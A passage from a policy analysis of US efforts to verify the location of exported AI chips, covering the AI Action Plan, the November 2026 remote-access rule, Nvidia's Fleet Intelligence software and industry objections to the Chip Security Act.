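The Commerce Department could already require location checks without the Chip Security Act. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it decides which chips need an export licence and can attach conditions to those licences. The department could therefore have required an exporter to Malaysia at any time to prove that its chips had stayed there. The Trump administration chose instead to explore the technology with the companies that would have to build it, and by early December 2026 it still appeared to have imposed no general requirement.

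### One bullet point in the AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, about eleven weeks after Tom Cotton introduced his bill. One bullet point in its passage on enforcing export controls covers location verification. The White House recommended that the Commerce Department, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP, the president's science office) and the National Security Council work "in collaboration with industry" to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips. The purpose was to ensure that the chips are not in "countries of concern".

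By writing "explore leveraging" rather than "require", the White House asked officials only to consider whether they could use location verification. The bullet point sets no deadline or standard of accuracy, and it puts no duty on anyone who makes, sells or owns a chip. But the wording is more favorable to the idea than "explore" suggests. By mentioning existing features, the White House accepted that today's chips might already have some of what a check needs, as Bill Foster had been telling reporters. It also chose the easier of the two tasks that Brass and Aarne had separated in 2024, showing that a chip is not in a restricted country.

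Other recommendations in the plan are much firmer. The next one is for Commerce to "establish" a joint effort with intelligence officials on chip enforcement around the world. They would watch for new diversion routes and then step up checks on end users in risky countries, especially where BIS has no export control officer. The following passage calls for Commerce to develop new controls on the parts that go into chipmaking machines. The sharpest contrast comes two pages later, under biosecurity, where the White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The White House was willing to propose a mandate, and to distrust a voluntary promise, when it thought the case was ready, but it evidently did not think so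 yet for chips.

The plan does not bind companies. The law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) calls it a policy blueprint, issued under an executive order President Trump signed in January. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as applying mainly to government and not to the private sector. When the White House (2025) announced the plan, Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, likewise said that its goals set expectations for the federal government. A president can direct his own departments, so Commerce had every reason to take the recommendation seriously, but no official could fine an exporter for ignoring it unless BIS first wrote it into a regulation or the terms of a licence. The announcement also listed more than 90 policy actions for the coming weeks and months, so officials had to divide their time between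 location verification and the rest.

Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) noted the overlap between the recommendation and the pending bill in Congress the day after the plan's release. The bill's sponsors later presented it as a way to carry out the plan. They are right that the White House shared their aim, but the plan does not support a legal requirement, which is what chipmakers were contesting.

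### Why officials held back

The administration had come into office complaining that export rules were too complicated. When Commerce dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a spokeswoman told Reuters that it was overly complex and bureaucratic, and promised a much simpler replacement. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, also called for simple export rules that year.

That preference could favor a location requirement or weigh against it. A location check could apply one condition everywhere, replacing tiers of countries with different quotas. But somebody has to set a time limit for every landmark and decide what happens when an honest owner fails the test because of a bad connection. An administration that wanted short rules might reasonably have wanted those details settled before putting any of them into law.

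Some officials also doubted that the problem was so hard. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said at a conference in June 2025 that people talk about AI chips as if they could be smuggled in a briefcase. He said they actually sit in server racks that are eight feet tall and weigh two tons, so it is easy to check that they are where they should be, Reuters reported. His description fits the newest systems, which Nvidia sells by the rack. But a typical server with eight of the previous generation's chips weighs about 130 kg, and two people can move it with a trolley. Counting racks also fails if the owner waits for the inspector to leave before moving the chips, as the Malaysian shell company did.

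Kratsios was more interested in technical measures. During a visit to South Korea in August 2025, he told Bloomberg that officials were discussing what software or physical changes to the chips might allow better location tracking, and that the plan explicitly included this. He added that he had not personally spoken about it to Nvidia or AMD, the two main American designers. The White House had called for exploring the idea with industry two weeks earlier, and Kratsios headed one of the three bodies responsible, though staff at the other two may have spoken to the companies. The physical changes he mentioned also went beyond what the bill's supporters needed, since the IAPS proposal relied on software and the security processors already in the chips.

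A commercial strategy lay behind these remarks. In the same part of the plan, the White House proposed to export the whole American "technology stack", from chips to AI models, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. If the United States failed to meet foreign demand, the White House argued, those countries would turn to its rivals. The plan doesn't connect that argument to location verification, but a foreign government choosing between American and Chinese suppliers may dislike a chip that reports to a server under American control, even if the chip sends only a signed random number. Requiring a badly designed check could drive away customers in the countries the plan was meant to win.

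The government also had a practical reason for caution. BIS cannot write firmware for an Nvidia chip, and it couldn't install that firmware anyway, because the chip accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. Any software check that runs on the chip's security processor therefore needs the designer's help. A government can order a company to help, but a company that has agreed to build the system will build a better one.

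These are decent arguments for exploring first, but weaker ones for exploring indefinitely. By the end of November 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan, officials had not published a standard that a location check would have to meet. IAPS had thought a working system might take six months. The most visible sign of the officials' work is that Bill Huizenga credited them with technical assistance on the bill.

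### Trackers in the packaging

On 13 August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in selected chip shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. The shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, investigators put trackers about the size of a smartphone on the shipping boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and in the servers themselves. Agents sometimes get a warrant from a judge to do this and sometimes need only their agency's approval. The practice goes back at least to 1985, when customs officers put a tracker in a crate of equipment from Hughes Aircraft.

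A hidden tracker and a location check can each show that hardware is in China. The tracker shows where a box or a server is, even while the chips are switched off and in transit. It needs no help from the owner and can lead agents to a particular warehouse, which is useful in court, but it stops being useful when its battery dies or someone finds it. A location check can't locate a chip in a crate, because the chip needs power to answer a challenge. Once the chip is installed, the check needs the owner's cooperation, and even a prompt answer doesn't give an address.

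The check has a great advantage because the proof of identity comes from the chip. A smuggler who finds a tracker can throw it away and keep the server, but cannot easily separate a chip from its private key. The check can also run for years and cover every chip instead of a few suspicious shipments.

Smugglers had learned to look for the trackers. Reuters cited court papers in which one participant in an alleged smuggling scheme warned another to check carefully for a tracker. A source in the trade had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing the devices from Dell and Super Micro servers. Trackers can still work, since searching takes time and a smuggler can miss one. The operation shows that the government accepted the need to follow chips after export well before it had decided whether to ask chipmakers for help.

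### Selling the H200 to China

The plan's passage on enforcement opens with the claim that denying advanced computing to foreign adversaries is a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, the best chip of the generation before Blackwell, to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. Nvidia still could not sell Blackwell chips there, or the Rubin chips due to follow them.

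The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse any licence for such chips to China or Macau. Now they would consider each application on its merits. At the same time, the government raised tariffs on imported chips of the same performance, as described in Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). This lets the government collect revenue on some of the chips sold to China. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan can incur a tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China.

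The chips have to pass through the United States because the rule requires an independent laboratory there to test them, though it may test a representative sample of each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States. Applications must also cover the buyer's physical security and how it screens its own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

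The cap is generous. If American customers took 300,000 chips of one model, China could legally receive 150,000, slightly more than Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled there in 2024. The testing is also odd, because chips bound legally for China get closer attention than chips going from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre, which American officials rarely get to see.

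The plan offered American technology to allies and proposed to deny it to adversaries. Selling China a chip one generation behind the best departs from that, and depends on a judgement that the gap is wide enough to be safe. Defenders of the policy can argue that it applies the plan's commercial logic to China, because Chinese developers who buy American chips keep writing software for them and send less money to Huawei. That may be true, and a buyer with a licensed supply of H200s also has less reason to pay a smuggler for the same model.

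The decision complicates location verification. When no H200 could legally be in China, any H200 found there was evidence of a crime. Now an operator would have to check the chip's identity against a list of those BIS had licensed, which attestation makes possible because every chip has its own key. Timing measurements cannot protect against diversion inside China, because an H200 moved from an approved internet company to a military laboratory across town would give much the same reading. Any Blackwell chip found in China is still evidence of a crime, and those are the chips a smuggler can sell for the most.

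### The rule of November 2026

During this period, the administration mostly made separate arrangements instead of setting one simple rule. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), it still applied many of the Diffusion Rule's security and customer-screening requirements, either through bilateral deals or case by case. In November 2025, for example, Commerce approved the sale of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both companies met security and reporting requirements.

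The general rule was issued in a hurry a year later, just after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of channelling Nvidia chips to China. He returned within two weeks. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen such a thing before. This matters for the Chip Security Act,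 which would leave most of the important choices to the Secretary of Commerce, because other parts of the government may decide what the Commerce Department's chip rules contain.

The first half of the rule, on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, closes a gap that BIS had deliberately left open. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the agency concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The new licence requirement applies when a data centre will supply such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. As Morrison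 Foerster explain, an operator can't avoid the requirement by spreading the work over several linked sites, and it also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

The second half, the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, deals with the kind of smuggling that location checks are meant to catch. Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security does not ask for location verification in the rule's summary or its list of main changes. Instead, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns them. American-owned buyers are exempt from the licence requirement if they file reports, which are due monthly, according to Stan.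 Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, a lower standing in the US export control system and new licence requirements for their countries.

Due diligence of this kind should catch a careless front company, and the threat to governments may persuade some of them to police their own ports. But both depend on what people record or choose to investigate. A monthly report can list 2,400 chips in a building in Johor a week after they left for Shenzhen. The burden also falls on every buyer without an American parent company. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced a new layer of compliance. He also worried about "vilifying an entire region".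 Those customers would benefit most from a cheap way to prove that their chips have not moved.

Under the rule, BIS can still make location checks a condition of individual licences for the five countries, and it is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. Rudometkin said his company would gladly promise to use a location-checking tool if that helped get its orders approved. On 30 November, eleven days after the rule took effect, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its own tool.

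## Nvidia's position and its location software

Nvidia came to that decision slowly. In the spring of 2025, while members of Congress were preparing the Chip Security Act, the company treated large-scale smuggling as barely plausible. Anthropic, an American AI developer that wanted tighter export controls, had cited customs cases in which smugglers hid chips in a fake pregnancy belly or packed them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should focus on innovation rather than tell "tall tales". In Taipei about two weeks later, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. He pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry one off in a backpack. He also said that Nvidia's customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying its products.

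David Sacks made the same point about weight the following month, but the point overlooks smaller servers that two people can move. Huang's point about customers is stronger for the large cloud companies, which need Nvidia's chips every year, than for a shell company that plans to place one order and disappear.

By July, Nvidia had stopped arguing that chips could not be smuggled into China and was arguing that buyers would struggle to use them. When the Financial Times reported that month on the $1 billion in controlled chips that had entered China in three months, the company replied that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because it provides service and support only for authorised ones. Large clusters need constant repair, and a buyer without a warranty has to find parts and engineers elsewhere. But if DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell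 chips, as Reuters reported in February 2026, at least one Chinese company could manage without Nvidia's support.

### No backdoors, no kill switches

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, explained the company's objections to controls inside the chip more fully in a post entitled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outside party to reach or control a device. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoors or kill switches and should not contain any.

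His main reason was that nobody can build a backdoor that only the right people will use. Hackers will look for it too, and if it is part of the hardware, the owner cannot remove it. His example was the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in 1993, with a built-in way for officials to read the messages it encrypted. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and the government eventually abandoned it.

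Reber also addressed the comparison with smartphones, whose owners can locate or wipe a lost phone. He argued that these optional software features, which the user controls, are entirely different from a permanent hardware function that the user can't control. Nvidia's later software closely fits his description of the optional kind, because the customer installs it, can read the code that runs on its machines, and can remove it.

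The post makes a good case against a kill switch but a much weaker one against the Chip Security Act. The bill required a location check, and nobody can use a signed random number to get into a chip or turn it off.

### What came out in December 2025

Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) gave the first public account of Nvidia's location software on 9 December, a day after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Nvidia had built technology that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. The company had demonstrated it privately in the preceding months but had not released it. It would be an optional software update that used the chips' confidential computing features, which protect data while a chip is processing it.

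An unnamed Nvidia official told Reuters that the company had built the software to let customers track the overall performance of their chips. The software would also estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. The feature would come first to Blackwell chips, which have more security features for attestation than the previous two generations, Hopper and Ampere. Nvidia was still examining what it could do for the older chips.

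Nvidia's on-the-record statement described an agent, a small background program installed by the customer, that would use telemetry (operating data such as temperature and power use) to monitor the "health, integrity and inventory" of a fleet of GPUs. The statement did not mention location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted that Nvidia did not deny having the capability to track location but had not formally confirmed it.

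On Wednesday 10 December Nvidia published its own announcement, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. It presented the service as a way to save energy, find hotspots and replace failing parts before they caused trouble. Customers would see their GPUs on a dashboard, all together or by "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. These zones were the closest thing in the post to location verification. Nvidia did not mention smuggling, export controls or reply times, and it repeated that its chips have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

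Nvidia also told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star carried, that the software did not let the company or anyone else disable a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that if Nvidia learned through the service that some of its chips were in China, it therefore could not switch them off, though it could probably use the data to work out how they had got there.

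These accounts are compatible, since a monitoring service can also estimate location. But Nvidia had publicly committed only to the monitoring, and the evidence that it had a working location check came from unnamed sources. The company had commercial reasons to describe the software as a monitoring service. Data-centre operators will gladly install a free tool that prevents breakdowns, and Chinese buyers, whose government suspected a backdoor, were about to decide whether to order H200s.

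Nvidia was also still playing down the kind of smuggling that a location check might catch. In the same week, it responded to a report that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips by telling CNBC that it had seen no evidence of "phantom datacenters". Smugglers supposedly build these to deceive Nvidia, then take them apart and rebuild them elsewhere. Nvidia said it pursued every tip but called the idea farfetched, although the Malaysian shell company had done much the same thing with its 2,400 chips.

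### From the customer's machine to Nvidia's cloud

Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. It is free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. Nvidia says it developed the service with feedback from early users, including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN. An undated Nvidia product page describes the same kind of agent and integrity check under the name GPU Health.

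Nvidia's *Usage*, Nvidia's *Architecture* and Nvidia's *Inventory*, three parts of the technical documentation, describe how a machine joins the service and what happens next:

1. The customer installs the agent on each machine that contains GPUs, which takes administrator rights.
2. The customer creates an enrolment token, a kind of password, on Nvidia's website. The agent exchanges it for credentials that let it send data to Nvidia. At this point, the customer can also type in the name of the machine's compute zone.
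3. The agent reads operating data from the GPUs and the rest of the machine, including power, temperature, memory use, network activity, errors and software versions. It then judges whether each component is healthy.
4. The agent sends the results to Nvidia's cloud, and the machine appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes.
5. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the service checks the integrity of the newer GPUs.
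6. The customer can look through the fleet on the dashboard, set up alerts and download reports.

The agent only reads data and cannot change a GPU's settings. Customers don't have to send the results to Nvidia. They can keep them in a local file or pass them to their own monitoring tools, but the machine then won't show up in Nvidia's service. A single command cancels the enrolment by deleting the credentials and the addresses of Nvidia's servers.

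Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's code under an open licence, so a suspicious customer can check what the program collects. This is a serious answer to the fear of spyware, but it covers only the customer's end. Nvidia's cloud service analyses the data on the company's own systems and keeps it for 365 days by default, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia also gathers anonymous information about faults across all its customers, which it plans to use to predict failures.

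### Checking the identity of the chip

The integrity check is the part of Fleet Intelligence closest to the 2024 proposals, because it uses attestation. As Nvidia describes the process, the agent requests measurements from the GPU of the software it is running, and the GPU signs them using certificates that lead back to Nvidia. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the chip's firmware, and reports a pass or a failure.

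The evidence also carries a fresh random number, which prevents a customer from reusing old evidence. A pass shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU produced the evidence and that nobody had tampered with the firmware the service measured. But a GPU would get the same result in Malaysia as in China, so a pass doesn't show where it is.

Only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips get this check. The service can also monitor the older Hopper, Ampere and Ada Lovelace families, the last two since version 1.4, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes. But it monitors them without attestation, as an Nvidia installation guide confirms for Hopper. The check is therefore unavailable for the H100 and H200, which are Hopper chips, and the A100, which is an Ampere chip. Much of the AI industry relied on these models before Blackwell.

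For the older chips, an inventory depends on serial numbers that ordinary software reads from the machine and that the chip does not sign. Nvidia found that its own software listed duplicate serial numbers for some GB200 chips, a harmless error that it fixed in version 1.3. A dishonest owner could do more harm by running an altered copy of the agent to report chips that are no longer there.

Nvidia may be able to close some of this gap. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes the location feature as relying on security functions that Nvidia's GPUs have had since Hopper, and the ping demonstration that Transformer reported used H100s, which are Hopper chips. The restriction may therefore result more from how Nvidia designed the service than from the limits of Hopper chips.

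### Where the reported location comes from

Fleet Intelligence's inventory report can include a country, region, city, latitude and longitude for every machine, according to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, a reference page for programmers. Each entry can also include the machine's public internet address, its compute zone, the serial numbers of its chips and the result of the integrity check. Nvidia does not explain on that page how it determines the country or the coordinates. The report format has no fields for a reply time, the name of a landmark server or a margin of error.

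| Evidence about a machine | Where it comes from | Documented by Nvidia? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute zone | The customer supplies the name | Yes |
| Public internet address | The machine's connection to the internet | Yes |
| Country, city and coordinates | Not explained | The result is documented, but not the method |
| Integrity of the GPU | The chip signs evidence, which Nvidia checks | Yes, for Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
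| Reply time to Nvidia's servers | Nvidia compares the delay with what it would expect from a given place | No, only press reports describe it |

The compute zone is only a label that the customer chooses, so a company can call a zone "Kuala Lumpur" wherever the machines are. In the first versions of the service, an administrator assigned machines to zones on the dashboard. Since version 1.4.2, the agent on the customer's machine has supplied the zone, using a name the customer gives it.

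The published code contains one clue about the coordinates. Nvidia's *machineinfo* (2026), a component of the agent, includes a function that uses the machine's public internet address to look up information about its provider. Nvidia could look up a country and city from an address in the same way, as many websites do. That would fit the unnamed official's remark that the result would be about as good as what other internet services offer, although the official was describing a method based on delay.

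No component listed for the agent's March 2026 release is devoted to measuring reply times. This is only weak evidence that Nvidia doesn't measure them, because in a ping-based check the distant server does the timing and could do so without special code on the customer's machine. Nvidia might also have the feature working privately, as it did in 2025, without having added it to the general service.

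The service already has some of what a ping-based check needs, since the chip receives a fresh random number and signs its answer. But the signature would have to come back quickly, because every 10 ms the chip spends preparing its evidence adds 1,000 km to the maximum distance. A full integrity check may therefore be too slow, and Nvidia would probably need a shorter exchange in which the chip does little more than sign the number.

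Suppose a company enrols a Blackwell server in Kuala Lumpur, ships it to Shenzhen and reconnects it through a relay in Malaysia. The compute zone stays the same because the agent keeps the stored name until somebody changes it. The integrity check passes because the chips are genuine. An address lookup finds the relay and places the server in Malaysia. Only the reply time would show that something was wrong. Without the relay, the server would appear in China on Nvidia's map, and an address lookup would be enough to catch the smuggler.

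A smuggler could also cancel the enrolment before packing the server. The dashboard would then show when the machine last reported to Nvidia. The service keeps offline machines on its list by default, and even if the customer chooses to have them removed automatically, they still appear in inventory reports. But somebody has to notice that the machine has stopped reporting and ask the owner why.

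### Reports that an outsider can check

In version 1.5, Nvidia added inventory reports that customers can download with Nvidia's digital signature. Anyone with Nvidia's public key and a free verification tool can confirm that a report came from Fleet Intelligence and has not been changed since. The feature makes more sense for an inspector than for an engineer trying to prevent breakdowns, and Nvidia's *Reports* recommends the signed reports for regulatory compliance, audits and supply chain checks.

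Nvidia's signature lets BIS officials check that nobody edited a report on its way to them, which they can't do with an ordinary spreadsheet from an exporter. But the signature doesn't show that the information in the report is correct. If an address lookup wrongly places a server in Malaysia, Nvidia will sign a report containing that error.

The customer also decides what the report covers, because a user can filter the inventory by compute zone, date or machine tags before downloading it. A customer with 1,000 servers, 100 of them missing, could report only the other 900 and still have a valid signature. An auditor can deal with this by comparing the serial numbers with Nvidia's sales records, or by watching the customer request an unfiltered report. BIS would have to insist on one of these steps, because the signature cannot show whether the list is complete.

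Later changes have made the service somewhat easier to use for this purpose. Version 1.8 added a chart of how many machines had stayed online over the previous ten days. In version 1.9 Nvidia renamed the "integrity check" field the "verification check" and shortened "geoLocation" to "location", which it said it did for clarity. An auditor cannot learn any more from the new names about how the service found the location.

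Nvidia's newer *Get inventory report* adds a second source of inventory data, "out-of-band" collection, which goes through a server's management controller. The controller is a small separate computer that technicians use to maintain a machine even when its main operating system is not running. Out-of-band collection could make an inventory more complete by including servers whose main operating system is down. But an owner who controls the building can unplug the controller's network cable as easily as any other.

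### A requirement for some foreign customers

Nvidia was apparently more positive about location checks in private than in public. Bill Foster said that company representatives had answered his technical questions about the Chip Security Act with "yeah, of course we can do this", Newsroom America reported in November 2026. They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in saying that it is workable, but his account is easy to believe because Nvidia had by then spent six months offering a service that listed each machine's country.

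Meanwhile, it had become much harder for Nvidia to play down smuggling. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker that buys Nvidia's chips, and two other men connected with the company. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks then asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether Huang's remarks about smuggling had misled officials who were deciding on licences for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). The Megaspeed scandal followed in November.

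On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia described the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Customers had presumably chosen to enrol most or all of these.

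A year earlier, Nvidia had announced the tool as a way to keep GPUs healthy and had left others to discuss location. Now it publicly described the tool as a defence against smuggling. It also gave up part of Reber's August 2025 argument, in which he stressed that the smartphone features were optional. A neocloud in Singapore that wants to buy from Nvidia will no longer have that choice, although the check is still software that the customer installs, not a fixed function of the chip.

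Neoclouds outside the United States are a sensible place to start requiring location verification. These companies buy large numbers of chips, and many are too new to have much of a reputation. Megaspeed was roughly this kind of company. Nvidia can also make verification a condition of sale without waiting for Congress, because few neoclouds could find another supplier with comparable chips.

Nvidia did not say in the announcement when the requirement would begin, whether it would apply to chips that customers already had, or what would happen to a neocloud that cancelled its enrolment. It also did not define "neocloud". A smuggler might avoid the requirement by ordering as a university or a manufacturer, or through a reseller whose business isn't cloud computing. The phrase "for BIS audits" suggests that customers will produce their records when officials ask for them. Nvidia did not promise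 to tell BIS when a machine disappears, which the March version of the Chip Security Act would have required someone to do.

Nvidia said it would continue its "post-shipment verifications" alongside the software, checking at customers' sites that products are still where they are supposed to be. It is also hiring a chief compliance officer and has set up a national security team to assess the risks posed by its customers as well as its products, Martin reported. A site visit can confirm that the servers on a list exist, and the software can check their location between visits. Using both would make the phantom data centre harder to fake, because the smuggler would have to make 2,400 chips appear to be online in Malaysia even after the inspectors had left.

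The company asked Congress to pass a law giving the new remote-access rules a firmer legal basis, but it did not endorse a requirement for location checks. It said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration on smuggling.

Three days later Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Tim Scott, the chairman. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). Two days before his Senate appearance, he had answered questions from House lawmakers in private for more than 11 hours.

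The senators discussed more than tracking technology. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) lists their main subjects as what Huang knew about possible diversion, the consequences for national security and his relationship with President Trump. In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott asking whether the country could trust such companies with its most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

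### Intel's attestation service

The Chip Security Act would apply to every American designer of advanced AI chips, and one of Nvidia's competitors, Intel, already runs a service related to Nvidia's integrity check. According to Intel's documentation, Intel Trust Authority checks attestation evidence from Intel processors. When a machine also contains an Nvidia GPU, it passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's service and returns both results together. Two chipmakers can therefore combine their proofs of identity, which would help a regulator who didn't want a separate system for every brand. Intel's service checks the integrity of the hardware and software but doesn't verify the machine's location. It also relies on Nvidia's service to check the GPU and returns an error if that service is unavailable.

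## The case against a mandate: chipmakers, outside critics and China

Nvidia, AMD and Intel neither endorsed nor openly opposed the Chip Security Act, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a critical analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Their trade associations have criticized the bill more openly.

### The trade associations' case

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and AMD among others, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. It also argued that rushing "complex, costly, and unproven security features" into law could damage global trust in American chips, as NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported in June.

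The complaint about testing dates from July 2025, when the SIA, TechNet and several other technology associations wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. According to Transformer, they wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. Engineers had shown a location check working on Nvidia's H100 chips, but a demonstration among willing participants doesn't establish how the check would perform in thousands of data centres, some run by people trying to defeat it.

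In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, answers its critics point by point. It calls the demand for more testing a Catch-22, because the associations oppose using the technology and then cite the lack of use as evidence that it won't work. It also quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". But a method can be feasible to develop without being reliable in use, and Nvidia's own method is undocumented, so it doesn't settle whether such verification is reliable.

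The associations have since won much of what they wanted. Bill Huizenga's June 2026 amendment requires a study before the rule, and Commerce could try pings on a smaller scale first because it is free to vary the requirements by region. CSIS would rather have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's standards body, run the study, so that the findings do not depend on assurances from companies with a product to sell.

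TechNet's essay repeats several of these objections and adds that some secure data centres are "air-gapped", or not connected to the internet, so a landmark server cannot ping their chips. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that does not respond may be switched off. Supporters reply that air-gapped sites could use audits or company statements instead. That would work, but it would also give smugglers a reason to declare a building air-gapped, and Commerce would have to decide which claims to believe.

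The SIA's word "costly" is harder to defend. CSIS puts the cost of designing one leading AI chip at more than $500 million. A year of landmark servers would cost at most about a fortieth of that, even at the top of IAPS's range. Companies would also have to pay for audits, lawyers and extra compliance staff. Even so, CSIS says the technical cost is not the chipmakers' main concern.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), an official cost estimate for the committee's version, leaves out most of the spending that worries the SIA. It puts the cost of the bill's mandates to private companies below $214 million a year, the level at which federal law treats a mandate as large. But that figure covers only companies that need no licence and would have to answer Commerce's requests for information. The law does not count new conditions on getting an export licence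 as a mandate, because nobody has a right to a licence.

### Where a chip is and who is using it

Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, raised a more basic objection within weeks of the bill's introduction. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025), he argued that a chip's location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. Hoefer wanted officials to look at who acquires chips, how they use them and whether they are likely to pass them on. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes built-in weaknesses in encryption, makes the same argument with almost the same example.

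Both are right about Singapore. The Commerce Department wrote its November 2026 rule on remote access because a chip can serve a Chinese company without leaving an approved building. But a location check tells an investigator least when the chip is where it should be, as in their example. If a Blackwell chip turns up in Shenzhen, somebody has broken the rules, whoever is using it. Better customer vetting can't replace the check, because vetting happens mostly before a sale, and the Malaysian shell company moved its chips after an inspection.

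Hoefer also had in mind a more ambitious system than most supporters propose, with real-time tracking, beacons and GPS parts. A ping-based check needs none of these. His reading was fair in May 2025, since the bill left the method largely open.

Shao (2026), a law student writing in a New York University journal, centres a longer critique on that vagueness. Shao worries that because every existing technique had known weaknesses, companies might have to install a check that adversaries could exploit. The note also cites a software industry group's complaint that Congress was looking for "an easy solution to a complex problem". Shao proposes rewriting the bill with clearer technical and enforcement provisions. The House committee has since partly addressed this by asking for *reliable* verification.

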